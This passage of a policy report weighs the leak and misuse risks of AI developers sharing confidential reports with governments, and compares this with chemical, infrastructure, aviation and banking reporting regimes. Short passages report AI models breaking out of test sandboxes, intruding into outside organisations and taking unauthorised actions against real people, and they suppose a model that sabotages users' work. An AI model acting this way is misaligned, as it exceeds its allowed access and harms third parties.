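The SEC case allows an unusually direct comparison between the government and private firms, because the same hacker took the same kind of information from both. Before he broke into EDGAR, he had taken unpublished earnings announcements from newswire services, the private firms that distribute companies' press releases.

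Training methods are probably more likely to get out through the companies than through governments, because the companies' researchers have to discuss them every day and governments have so far collected very little about them. The known thefts at OpenAI and Google fit this pattern.

An ordinary government office probably protects incident reports and security plans less well than a leading developer would. The OCC's staff kept sensitive facts about many banks in their email, and for 21 months they didn't notice that someone else was reading it. Companies can also miss security failures for months. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The break-ins began by April, but the company found them only in July, when it audited its tests after a similar accident at OpenAI, according to Gallagher, Manson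 and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*.

The comparison is mainly useful for deciding where to spend money on security. A developer that demands a level 4 office while running its own research at level 2 would protect its methods better by improving its own security first.

### Why nobody can calculate a leak rate

A leak rate is the number of leaks divided by the number of chances for one to happen, and nobody knows either number. Agencies can count only the leaks they discover. A spy who copies a file has reason to hide it, and an official who describes a training method to a friend in conversation leaves no record. Nobody has counted how many government offices hold companies' secrets, or for how long.

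An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that ten serious leaks from government offices came to light over ten years. The rate then depends on two guesses:

| Offices holding companies' secrets | If every leak came to light | If only one leak in ten came to light |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% per office per year | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The highest estimate is 100 times the lowest. A company willing to share at estimates up to 1.5% would refuse under one set of guesses and accept under the other three, even though it would know the same facts about the leaks in each case. Counting documents instead of offices would not help, because a single event like the Canadian breach of 125,000 documents would outweigh all the others.

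Governments are also slow to discover breaches, which makes the most recent years look safer than they were. Intruders had access to a Pentagon personnel database from October 2025 to July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Database Breach Exposes Personal Information of More Than 3 Million* (2026). That breach exposed personal details, not company secrets, but it shows that a large department can overlook an intruder for months.

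| Incident | Time before discovery |
|---|---|
| Recording device at OpenAI | About 2 days |
| Intrusion into CISA's chemical-plant tool | 3 days |
| Anthropic's models breaking into outside organisations | About 3 months |
| Intrusion into the Pentagon personnel database | About 9 months |
| Intrusion into the OCC's email | About 21 months |

If someone had broken into CAISI in May 2026, when it signed its latest agreements, and stayed hidden as long as the OCC's intruders did, CAISI would find out in February 2028.

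Past rates may also be a poor guide to future ones, because attackers have changed. Officials in Canada and at the Commission linked the autumn's attacks to AI tools. Antena 3 reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, and a colleague warned staff that people can't respond fast enough to attackers who work at machine speed. Defenders have better tools too, and nobody yet knows which side will gain more.

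### What security audits add

Audits can find weak security before anyone exploits it, so they partly make up for the lack of a known leak rate. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the federal government and holds its suppliers' documents. Its inspector general published an audit on 27 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Breach and GSA Audit Highlight Risks to Personnel and Operations*, the auditors found 116 sensitive documents that staff had shared with every user at the agency, including suppliers' proprietary material and security plans for buildings. The software meant to detect such sharing had missed them, partly because staff had not fully reviewed its search terms.

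The GSA found no sign that outsiders had seen the documents, agreed to restrict them and said it had already improved its controls. No leak is known to have followed, so the case would not appear in any count of leaks. But need-to-know access should prevent this kind of failure, which could have let a dishonest employee read a supplier's secrets without breaking into anything.

In January 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the yearly security ratings of 23 large civilian agencies. Inspectors general had rated no more than eight of them effective in any year from 2017 to 2022. The White House budget office counted 32,211 security incidents at federal agencies in the 2023 financial year, 11 of them major. Most such incidents don't involve companies' secrets, so the total is a better measure of the defenders' workload than of the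 risk to a developer.

These ratings cover whole agencies. An office with 15 readers on an isolated network could be much safer than its department, while an office that uses the department's ordinary email would be no safer. A developer would learn more from one audit of the receiving office's systems than from all the government-wide figures.

### Findings that would change the argument

So far, the known harm to companies from agencies' leaks is smaller than the companies' warnings suggest. Their demand for firm assurance would look stronger if Canadian investigators found that the NEXCOL intruders had copied product details and that a competitor or foreign state had used them. It would look weaker if a hired team of skilled attackers spent several months trying to break into a receiving office and failed. If JPMorgan resumed electronic sharing once the OCC had repaired its systems, that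 would suggest better security can restore companies' trust.

Supporters of a secure office can fairly point out that the OCC lost emails, while CISA's encrypted files apparently stayed secret. But they should specify in advance which precautions are sufficient, rather than blame each new leak on inadequate security. A leak from an office that had taken all those precautions would then count against their view. If the federal testing framework turned out to rely on ordinary email, that would count against the government's current arrangements, but not against the idea of a secure office.

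The OCC case gives some support to people who want to leave secrets with the company, since examiners could keep supervising banks while electronic sharing was partly suspended. Evidence that insiders at several AI companies had been passing training methods to foreign states would weaken their argument, because the secrets would be leaking from the place they consider safest. The New York Fed leak also matters for their approach, since inspectors might have former colleagues at a competitor.

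Advocates of openness care most about how much harm each leaked document did. The EDGAR thieves profited only because the earnings were still secret, and a forged email about a vaccine would have fooled fewer people if the originals had been public. Both cases favour publishing more and sooner. The Canadian breach could favour caution instead. If investigators found that a foreign service had learned about an unannounced weapon by studying thousands of routine permit forms, officials would have to be more careful about which routine facts AI companies publish.

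## Whether officials will misuse or pass on what they learn

Even if strong security keeps outsiders from reading a developer's report, officials with access can still use it for purposes it wasn't meant for. They might use it against the company in an unrelated dispute, use it to help a rival, or pass it to other offices. They might also later join a competitor and take what they learned with them. The most evidence on these risks comes from the United States in 2026, because the Trump administration fell out with Anthropic while the company was still giving the Commerce Department its models to test.

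### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to run models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful use" of the company's Claude models, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

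The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might alter Claude so it would not perform national-security tasks. Anthropic called the designation retaliation for its views. Two courts have ruled under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin found in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising it, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The law there covers only sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". In September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, under a law that covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the test was what Anthropic does, not why, and had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

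Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, with support from seventeen former national security officials who served under presidents of both parties. The officials argue that Hegseth decided first and found reasons afterwards, since he announced the decision four days before making the formal finding (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

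No public account of the dispute describes officials using anything that Anthropic reported for safety testing. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court relied on Anthropic's training of the model, its theoretical ability to send updates, and Claude's reported refusals of government tasks. The Pentagon would have learned of those refusals as a customer. The case is therefore strong evidence that a government may punish a developer it has quarrelled with, but not that confidential reporting makes this easier.

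The appeals ruling could still make developers more careful about what they report. The majority treated training a model to refuse certain tasks as a way of "manipulating" the product. A good safety report describes what the model refuses, how often, and how the developer trained it to refuse. If the ruling stands, a department in a contract dispute could try to use such a report as evidence against the company that wrote it.

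### The June order on foreign users

On 12 June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that had surveyed developers in 2024, directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Another company had apparently warned the bureau that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* also mentions suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5.

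The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had led White House AI policy until March, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was less than cooperative when officials asked for a fix. A source close to the company told the Washington Examiner that its staff had met officials online every day since first hearing of the problem. Anthropic said the department had cited only a vague risk (Combs, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official called the Pentagon fight completely unrelated and said the administration's "hands were tied" (Axios, *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline*, 2026). NDTV reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, saying the company had addressed the safety concerns.

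Anthropic's own reports do not seem to have caused the trouble. But if the tip came from another company, the case shows how a firm could use a reporting channel to harm a competitor. The tip may be the "Amazon report" that Axios mentions and Anthropic publicly dismissed. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also builds its own models. An honest warning can look identical to a self-interested one, so the office that receives a warning should repeat the test itself and show the evidence to the company concerned.

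A more relevant case for a developer deciding whether to report came later that month, when OpenAI showed the government its GPT-5.6 models and what they could do. Officials then asked the company to release them first to a small group of trusted partners, and it agreed, calling this a short-term step. The wider release followed on 9 July (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), so the preview delayed it by about two weeks. This is the clearest public case of a voluntary disclosure leading to a restriction on the company that made it. Officials look at models early in order to act on what they find, so this isn't misuse, but a developer should weigh the possible delay when deciding whether to report.

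OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order. This might be because of the Pentagon dispute, or because Anthropic's models were already in use while OpenAI could still change its launch plans.

### Who runs the testing office

Collin Burns' removal from CAISI in April involved the opposite fear, that the person in charge of testing might favour a former employer. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the Commerce Department gave a milder account, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying it had decided to move in a different direction, choosing Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding.

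Some caution was reasonable because CAISI's director can learn about unreleased models from all five of the largest American developers. Google or Microsoft might well object to a director who had just left a competitor. Burns had removed his financial conflict by giving up his Anthropic equity, but he still had friends there. However, he had also worked at OpenAI, and none of these accounts mentions any concern about that. A neutral rule on former employers would have covered both companies, so the administration's quarrel with Anthropic is the more likely explanation, although the department has never said so.

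Fall, a former Energy Department official, left in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official as saying that everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that a permanent director might arrive within weeks, but CAISI still had none in November. A developer that relied on the director's word about how CAISI would treat its files would have needed that word from three people in about three months, and only written terms that bind the next director would have outlasted these changes.

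### Officials with money in AI companies

No public source shows an official with a stake in one AI company reading a rival's confidential reports. Two people have had government roles close enough to such information to raise the concern. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, advised the president until May 2025, and the cost-cutting team associated with him had access to many agencies' computers. Sacks ran White House AI policy under ethics waivers that let him take part although he still held some investments.

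Sacks kept his influence after leaving. The Brennan Center cites media reports that he helped persuade Trump to delay the June executive order and dropped his opposition once the review period was cut from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as carrying on the work of Sacks and another departing adviser. Shaping policy this way doesn't require access to company files, so it is not evidence of misuse.

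The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because no agency publishes a list of who has opened developers' reports. Every year, the receiving office could give each company a list of who has opened its reports. A company that found an unexpected name could ask why that person needed the file.

### Choosing the trusted partners

Executive Order 14409 gives officials a more direct way to help or hurt a company. It lets developers work with the government to choose which trusted partners receive a covered frontier model before everyone else. The White House says the aim is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and the order rules out compulsory licensing.

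Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that a government role in the choice could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A scholar quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* approved of the order's general approach but feared the review could favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

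Suppose two banks want a new model that finds flaws in their software. If officials approve only one, that bank can repair its systems a month before the other, and the developer loses an early customer. Just Security points out that a model might stay indefinitely with the government and a few partners, so the advantage could last much longer than a month. Nobody has to publish a decision or give a reason, and neither bank could easily challenge the choice because the framework is secret. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described partner status as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America, and companies did not know how to get it.

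So far, no source shows that officials have excluded a partner or a developer for political reasons. Despite its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic attended the August briefing on the framework, according to Forlini, and Reuters lists it among the six companies that met administration officials on 3 December. Smaller developers may have more to fear. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that they worry customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

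Officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners and give every rejected applicant written reasons. These steps would make a political decision harder to hide, and they wouldn't reveal a developer's customer list.

### What happens when a report travels

An official can also do harm by sharing a report for a good reason. As an illustration, if the receiving office sends a full report to four other bodies, and each of the five has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that none of them leaks it that year is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. That leaves about a 9.6% chance of at least one leak.

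| Who holds the full report | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| The receiving office | 2% |
| The office and one other agency | 4.0% |
| Five holders | 9.6% |
| Five holders, one of which has an 8% chance of a leak | 15.1% |
| The office alone, while four others get only a short warning | 2% |

Over three years, the chance of at least one leak among the five holders rises to about 26%. The easiest way to reduce the risk is the short warning in the last row. It would still have a 9.6% chance of leaking each year, but it would contain much less to steal.

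Real holders are not fully independent. If all five used the same flawed software, one attack could reach every copy. Leaks would then tend to happen together, so years with at least one leak would be less common than the table suggests, but the leaks would be harder to contain.

**Intelligence agencies.** These agencies have a strong claim to see evidence about cyberattacks and foreign threats. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that wants defenders to get new models quickly, opposes giving the whole government access to unreleased models because that would expose the models to theft. It would limit access to vetted teams, but its list of possible teams covers CISA, the NSA, Cyber Command, the national laboratories, parts of the intelligence community, the FBI's cyber units and financial-sector security centres. If seven holders each had a 2% risk of a leak per year, the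 chance of at least one leak in a year would be 13%.

The NSA also has mixed roles. It decides which models the June order covers, but it also uses AI models itself. Axios reported in April that it was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only about 40 organisations could access at the time. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then trying to remove Anthropic's products. A developer should ask for a written rule on whether the NSA may show a test result to the Pentagon's buyers or lawyers. It should also ask what happens to newly reported software flaws, because the government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use.

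**Contractors.** An outside testing firm may work for several developers as well as the government, and its mistakes can affect all of them. Nolan describes a 2026 accident in which the security firm Irregular incorrectly set up a test for Meta. Meta's model reached the internet, broke into another company's systems and changed them. Irregular was working for Meta, but a contractor hired by a government could make the same mistake. The contract should list the firm's other clients and bar the same staff from testing two competitors' unreleased models.

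**Foreign AI institutes.** Sharing with foreign institutes could save two governments from testing the same model separately. But a promise by an American office doesn't bind a foreign one, which has its own records laws, courts and ministers. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026), it was still unclear in October whether the federal framework allows such sharing. Allies want to take part. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said it was "very important" to include trusted and strategic partners, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Axios also reported that Washington was restricting Europe's access to frontier models.

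A company that lets a second government test its models accepts that the government may publish the results. In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute announced that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, and it is now building tighter controls. The announcement helped the public but embarrassed both companies, so an agreement to share should settle who may publish results as well as who may read them.

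### Which remedies would have helped in 2026

**Purpose limits.** An agreement could let officials use a report only to assess and reduce the dangers of AI models, and name the uses it forbids, such as contract disputes, tax, immigration and lawsuits against the company. Breaches of any such rule are hard to prove, because an official can't forget what a report contained and a department can always say that it learned the same thing elsewhere.

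Lawmakers could put the burden of proof on the department. Before punishing a developer, the department would have to identify the source of each important piece of evidence, and an inspector would check its answer against the receiving office's access logs. In the Pentagon case, the inspector would have checked whether anyone in the department had opened Anthropic's test results before 27 February. The designation would probably have gone ahead anyway, since its public justification didn't depend on those results, but the check would have removed doubt about whether officials had used them.

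**Separating testers from enforcers and buyers.** CAISI and the British institute neither regulate AI companies nor buy most of the government's software, which makes their purpose easier to trust. The June order weakened this separation by creating a second track outside CAISI for testing cyber capabilities, which could confuse companies about which agency does what, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight placed in a civilian agency rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus", Nolan reports.

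Giving the reports to a civilian agency would not be enough, because CAISI and the bureau that restricted Anthropic's models both belong to the Commerce Department and answer to the same secretary. The law would have to stop the secretary from asking CAISI for a company's file, or at least require a written request that the inspector could see. In Europe, the AI Office receives developers' reports and also enforces the rules against the same developers. It can't separate these jobs completely, but it could use different staff for each and require the enforcement team to request each document formally.

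**Divestment and cooling-off periods.** A US criminal law already forbids federal employees from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, but the government can grant waivers, as it did for Sacks. In an office that holds every leading developer's secrets, no one with shares, options or other financial interests in an AI developer should be allowed to read another developer's reports, and no one should be able to waive this rule. This rule would not have excluded Burns. A separate rule could keep new staff away from the files of their former employers and those companies' closest competitors for a year.

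Federal rules on jobs after government are weaker. They mostly restrict former officials from lobbying their old colleagues, and don't generally stop a tester from joining a company right after examining its competitors' models. Procurement law is stricter, and bars officials with important roles in contracts worth more than $10 million, for a year, from taking pay from the contractor. Congress could apply a similar ban to AI testers. Most launch plans become public within a year, though a training method may stay valuable for longer.

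Few skilled engineers would accept a year without work in their field, so the government might have to pay them for that year. If three of a receiving office's 15 staff left each year, paying them in full, at the $400,000 per person assumed earlier, would cost $1.2 million, or 15% of the proposed coordinator's budget. The ban also needs a rule on contact with former colleagues, because the person who handed over the documents in the New York Fed leak still worked there.

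**Consent before sharing.** Intelligence agencies often share documents on the condition that the recipient asks the originator before passing them on. Developers could ask for the same condition, with each request naming the recipient and purpose. But a company with a dangerous model could then block a warning about it, so the office that receives the reports should need consent to pass on a full report but only have to notify the company when it sends out a short warning. Consent also means little if a company is afraid to refuse, so officials should not tell the agencies that buy its products which requests it turned down.

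**An inspector who reports to the legislature.** All these rules depend on someone outside the receiving office who can read its logs. Most federal departments have inspectors general, but the president can remove them, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office is a better model because it works for Congress and its head serves a 15-year term. Its auditors would need security clearances and a legal right to see every request for a developer's file. They could publish the number and type of improper uses and give the details to senior members of both parties. An inspector would usually discover misuse only after it happened, and could not make Congress act on it.

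### Acting on evidence of danger

Critics of strict limits on how officials may use the reports object that such limits could prevent officials from acting even when they have proof of a danger. A company might even report a fault to protect itself from punishment for it.

Officials should be free to act on the danger a report describes, but not to use the report for unrelated purposes. Suppose a developer reports that its model escaped from a test network. Officials should be able to demand repairs, warn the victims, ask the developer to delay the launch and, if the law allows it, order the developer to suspend the model. They should not be able to cite the report when deciding on visas for the developer's staff or on an unrelated government contract.

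Rules on fines are harder to write, because companies will disclose less if an honest report leads straight to a fine, but complete immunity would let a careless company escape punishment just by sending an email. Lawmakers could bar regulators from using the report itself to fine a company that reported promptly and fully, but let them investigate the same event with their ordinary powers and punish what they find. A company that hid something or left the fault unrepaired would lose this protection.

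The government's own use of AI creates another difficulty. If a test shows that a model sometimes sabotages its users' work, the Pentagon needs to know, even if it is suing the company that made the model. The testing office could send the same short warning to every agency that uses the model, after giving the company a copy and a few days to reply. If the warning can't wait that long, a senior official could sign a statement describing the danger and send the warning at once. The inspector would receive the statement the same day.

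## What made confidential reporting work in other industries

Other industries have used many of these safeguards for years, so there is some evidence of how well they work. Chemical makers let foreign inspectors into their plants, owners of power and water systems describe their weak points to the federal government, pilots report their own mistakes, and banks show examiners nearly everything. Some of these disclosures are voluntary and others are required, which matters when judging whether a promise of secrecy persuaded anyone to share information.

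### Foreign inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now binds 193 countries. Some ingredients of pesticides, plastics and ink can also be used to make chemical weapons, so ordinary factories have to declare what they make and let in inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In the late 2010s the inspectors made about 240 industrial visits a year. The inspectors come from many countries, including some whose chemical companies would like to know how a competitor's plant works.

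OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits what inspectors can take away. The organisation may require only the minimum information it needs, and staff see confidential files only on a need-to-know basis. A country gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to read about its plants. Inspectors may not record information unrelated to the treaty that they come across by chance. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there. Staff also sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. Guidance from the OPCW (2008) grades documents partly by how much disclosure could hurt a company and how much it could help others.

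During a visit, the plant can point out equipment, papers or areas that are sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The treaty's inspection rules then allow "managed access", in which staff may clear papers from offices, cover control panels and log off computers. The host country can also limit tests on a chemical sample to checking for substances on the treaty's lists. The inspectors' analysis equipment has a "blinded" mode for this, which displays only matches with a database of weapons-related chemicals. If a plant hides something from the inspectors, the host country must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden item isn't part of a weapons programme.

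Chemical companies helped design these rules. Their trade bodies advised the negotiators during the 1980s, and several countries held trial inspections at working plants to find out what the plants could shield. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, compared the draft rules with those for nuclear inspections and for treaties on missiles and conventional forces, so the negotiators had earlier models to draw on. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later urged the Senate to ratify the treaty, partly for commercial reasons. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, and the association warned that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in sales.

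The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a company little help after a leak. The head of the OPCW, which carries out the treaty's inspections, can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them, but the organisation accepts no liability for what they disclose. A 1998 US law gives American companies more protection. A federal employee who wilfully discloses confidential business information from the inspections faces up to five years in prison. A company can also sue the US government for damage that the OPCW's inspectors cause.

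No public record shows a company's trade secret leaking through an industrial inspection, but the OPCW has had other security problems. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside its headquarters with a car full of equipment for breaking into its Wi-Fi. In 2019, confidential papers from an investigation in Syria became public despite the five-year agreements, and an internal inquiry blamed two former inspectors.

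### Weak points in power and water systems

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress wanted the owners of essential systems to tell the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) where they were vulnerable. To reassure them, Congress passed the Critical Infrastructure Information Act in 2002. The rules set out in eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006) are stricter than anything that now covers AI reports. Federal, state and local agencies must treat the information as exempt from public records requests. Nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent, and regulators may not use it for "collateral regulatory purposes" unless both the company and the programme's manager agree.

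A federal official who knowingly discloses the information without authority faces up to a year in prison and must lose their job. The office has to tell the company about a leak unless that would harm an investigation or national security. Protection begins when the office receives the information, and a company can ask the office to return or destroy a submission that doesn't qualify. The rules also cover business-sensitive information whose release would do no substantial competitive harm, so an embarrassing report can qualify even if it contains no trade secret. The office can still give the information to criminal investigators and Congress.

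Companies were slow to respond. FCW's *Pondering private infrastructure data* reported in July 2004 that the office had received 19 submissions, all after it asked for something specific, and had rejected six. The office's director, Frederick Herr, said the first lesson was that companies don't volunteer information just because an office exists. *Not Much Infrastructure Information Is Being Shared*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, gives a slightly later count of 29 submissions, of which the office had accepted 22. The head of a technology trade group blamed the slow response on daunting paperwork and a lack of confidence.

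The Government Accountability Office's evaluation *Information Sharing* (2006) found that DHS had received about 290 submissions by January 2006 and had trained about 750 people to handle them. But DHS had not defined what information it needed or how it would use it, and had issued no warnings based on what it had received. Auditors also found that infrastructure owners wanted to know who would see their information and what they would gain by submitting it. The legal guarantee was already strong, so a stronger one would probably not have solved most of these problems. An archived DHS page, *PCII Protections from Disclosure*, stated in 2016 that no court had overturned the protections.

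Some AI reports might already qualify. A warning that a model can break into power-station software might, because it concerns a potential attack on critical infrastructure, but an account of how the developer trained the model probably would not. The developer would have to volunteer the warning, label it correctly and send it to the programme's office or an official the programme has authorised to receive it. Under the rules, that official can work at another federal agency, so the programme could authorise someone at CAISI.

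### Sharing signs of cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers smaller, more urgent pieces of information, such as the technical traces of an attack. Companies that share this information keep its trade-secret protection and legal privilege, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The Act also shields companies from some lawsuits, exempts what they share from public records laws, and limits federal agencies to using it for cybersecurity. GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015* credits the Act with leading to automated sharing tools that companies and other non-federal bodies had lacked.

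The main tool, a free service run by the agency CISA, had 304 participants in 2020 and 105 in 2024, according to DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). Participants outside the federal government fell from 252 to 87. The number of items shared recovered from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but mostly because of one company, which supplied 89% of the items in the public collection. The service costs about $1 million a month.

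The legal protections stayed the same throughout this decline, so they can't explain it. The inspector general blamed CISA for making too little effort to recruit participants. Security concerns contributed to the earlier fall in volume. In 2022 a federal agency that had shared about 9 million items stopped participating, and The Record reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns.

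Congress gave the Act an expiry date, which has added to companies' uncertainty. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, was revived in November, lapsed briefly again in early 2026, and now runs only until 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version as of early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee in charge, has held up a long renewal over concerns about free speech.

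The expiry date also affects AI developers, because the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, known as Gold Eagle, relies on the Act. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes industry groups saying the programme is "fundamentally at risk" without the Act. However, the first lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). That lapse lasted six weeks, which is too short to tell whether companies expected Congress to restore the protections quickly or whether the protections matter less to them than their trade bodies claim.

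### Pilots' reports to NASA

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake weeks before, but the warning had not spread beyond that airline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which doesn't regulate them, took over receiving the reports. The joint system began in April 1976, according to NASA (2021).

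NASA's analysts read each report and remove the names of people and companies before anything reaches the FAA. They send the part of the form with the pilot's name back to the pilot, so NASA has no name left to leak and the pilot has proof of having reported. The exceptions are reports about accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rules out using reports submitted to the program, or anything derived from them, in enforcement except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation from another source, it will usually waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it promptly. Air Facts Journal points out that the FAA often does have information from other sources. The agency can therefore still investigate, and AI regulators might adopt the same compromise for honest reports.

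NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It says no reporter's identity has ever leaked from the system. If so, the chance of a leak from any one report is very probably below about 1.3 in a million. The regulation sets no special penalty for a leak, so the record depends more on how NASA handles the forms than on the threat of prison.

In 2018, the system's online database contained only about 7% of the reports it had collected, according to the pilots' association AOPA. In an older account by InvestigateWest, the programme's director complained that its funding had been flat since 1997. The FAA provides that money, so NASA's office depends on the regulator for its budget, though it works independently. An FAA circular also describes an advisory committee from across the aviation community, which helps outsiders check that the system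 works.

Pilots report mistakes as individuals, whereas AI companies would be reporting secrets. A closer comparison is a programme that began in 2007, in which more than 40 airlines share flight data. MITRE, a nonprofit, holds the data, and the FAA sees combined results without airlines' names. Even so, a record of a steep landing is worth much less to a rival airline than an AI training method is to a rival AI company.

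### What bank examiners see

Federal bank examiners can inspect any of a bank's books and records, including weak loans, acquisition plans and legal advice. At the largest banks they have permanent desks, as some outside assessors now do at AI companies. A 2006 law lets a bank give its regulator legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar law would be useful to AI developers, since Anthropic withholds privileged material from its resident evaluators.

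Federal records law has a separate exemption for examination reports. The reports remain the regulator's property, so a bank generally can't publish its own rating. An examiner who reveals borrowers' names or the collateral for their loans faces up to a year in prison, and prosecutors can use other laws against other leaks. For a year after leaving, a senior examiner can't take pay from a bank he or she recently oversaw. Breaking that rule can lead to a fine of up to $250,000 and a ban from working in banking for up to five years. In Britain, an official who unlawfully discloses confidential information from financial supervision can go to prison for two years.

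The roughly 4,300 insured banks in the United States take part because they have to. The system has kept going through serious leaks, including those of New York Fed documents and OCC emails. The drawback of its secrecy is that depositors can't see supervisors' warnings about their bank. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings, about three times as many as similar banks.

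### The regimes compared

| Regime | Main guarantee | Who holds the information | Penalty for a leak | Participation | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical inspections | Minimum collection; plants can shield unrelated secrets | OPCW; some papers stay at the plant | Discipline and loss of immunity; up to five years in prison for US officials | 193 countries; compulsory for plants | Russian hacking attempt in 2018; leak of papers on Syria in 2019 |
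| Protected infrastructure information | Records exemption; no regulatory or civil-court use without consent | An office in CISA and agencies it approves | Up to one year in prison and loss of job | About 290 submissions by January 2006; voluntary | Few early submissions and no warnings based on them by 2006 |
| 2015 Act | Records exemption; protection from some lawsuits; cybersecurity use only | CISA and the participants who receive it | Agencies' own sanctions | 105 participants in 2024, down from 304 in 2020; voluntary | Two lapses; loss of a major contributor |
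| Aviation reports | Names removed; no use in enforcement except for accidents and crimes | NASA | None in the FAA's rule | Over 10,000 reports a month; voluntary | No known leak of a reporter's identity; most reports unpublished |
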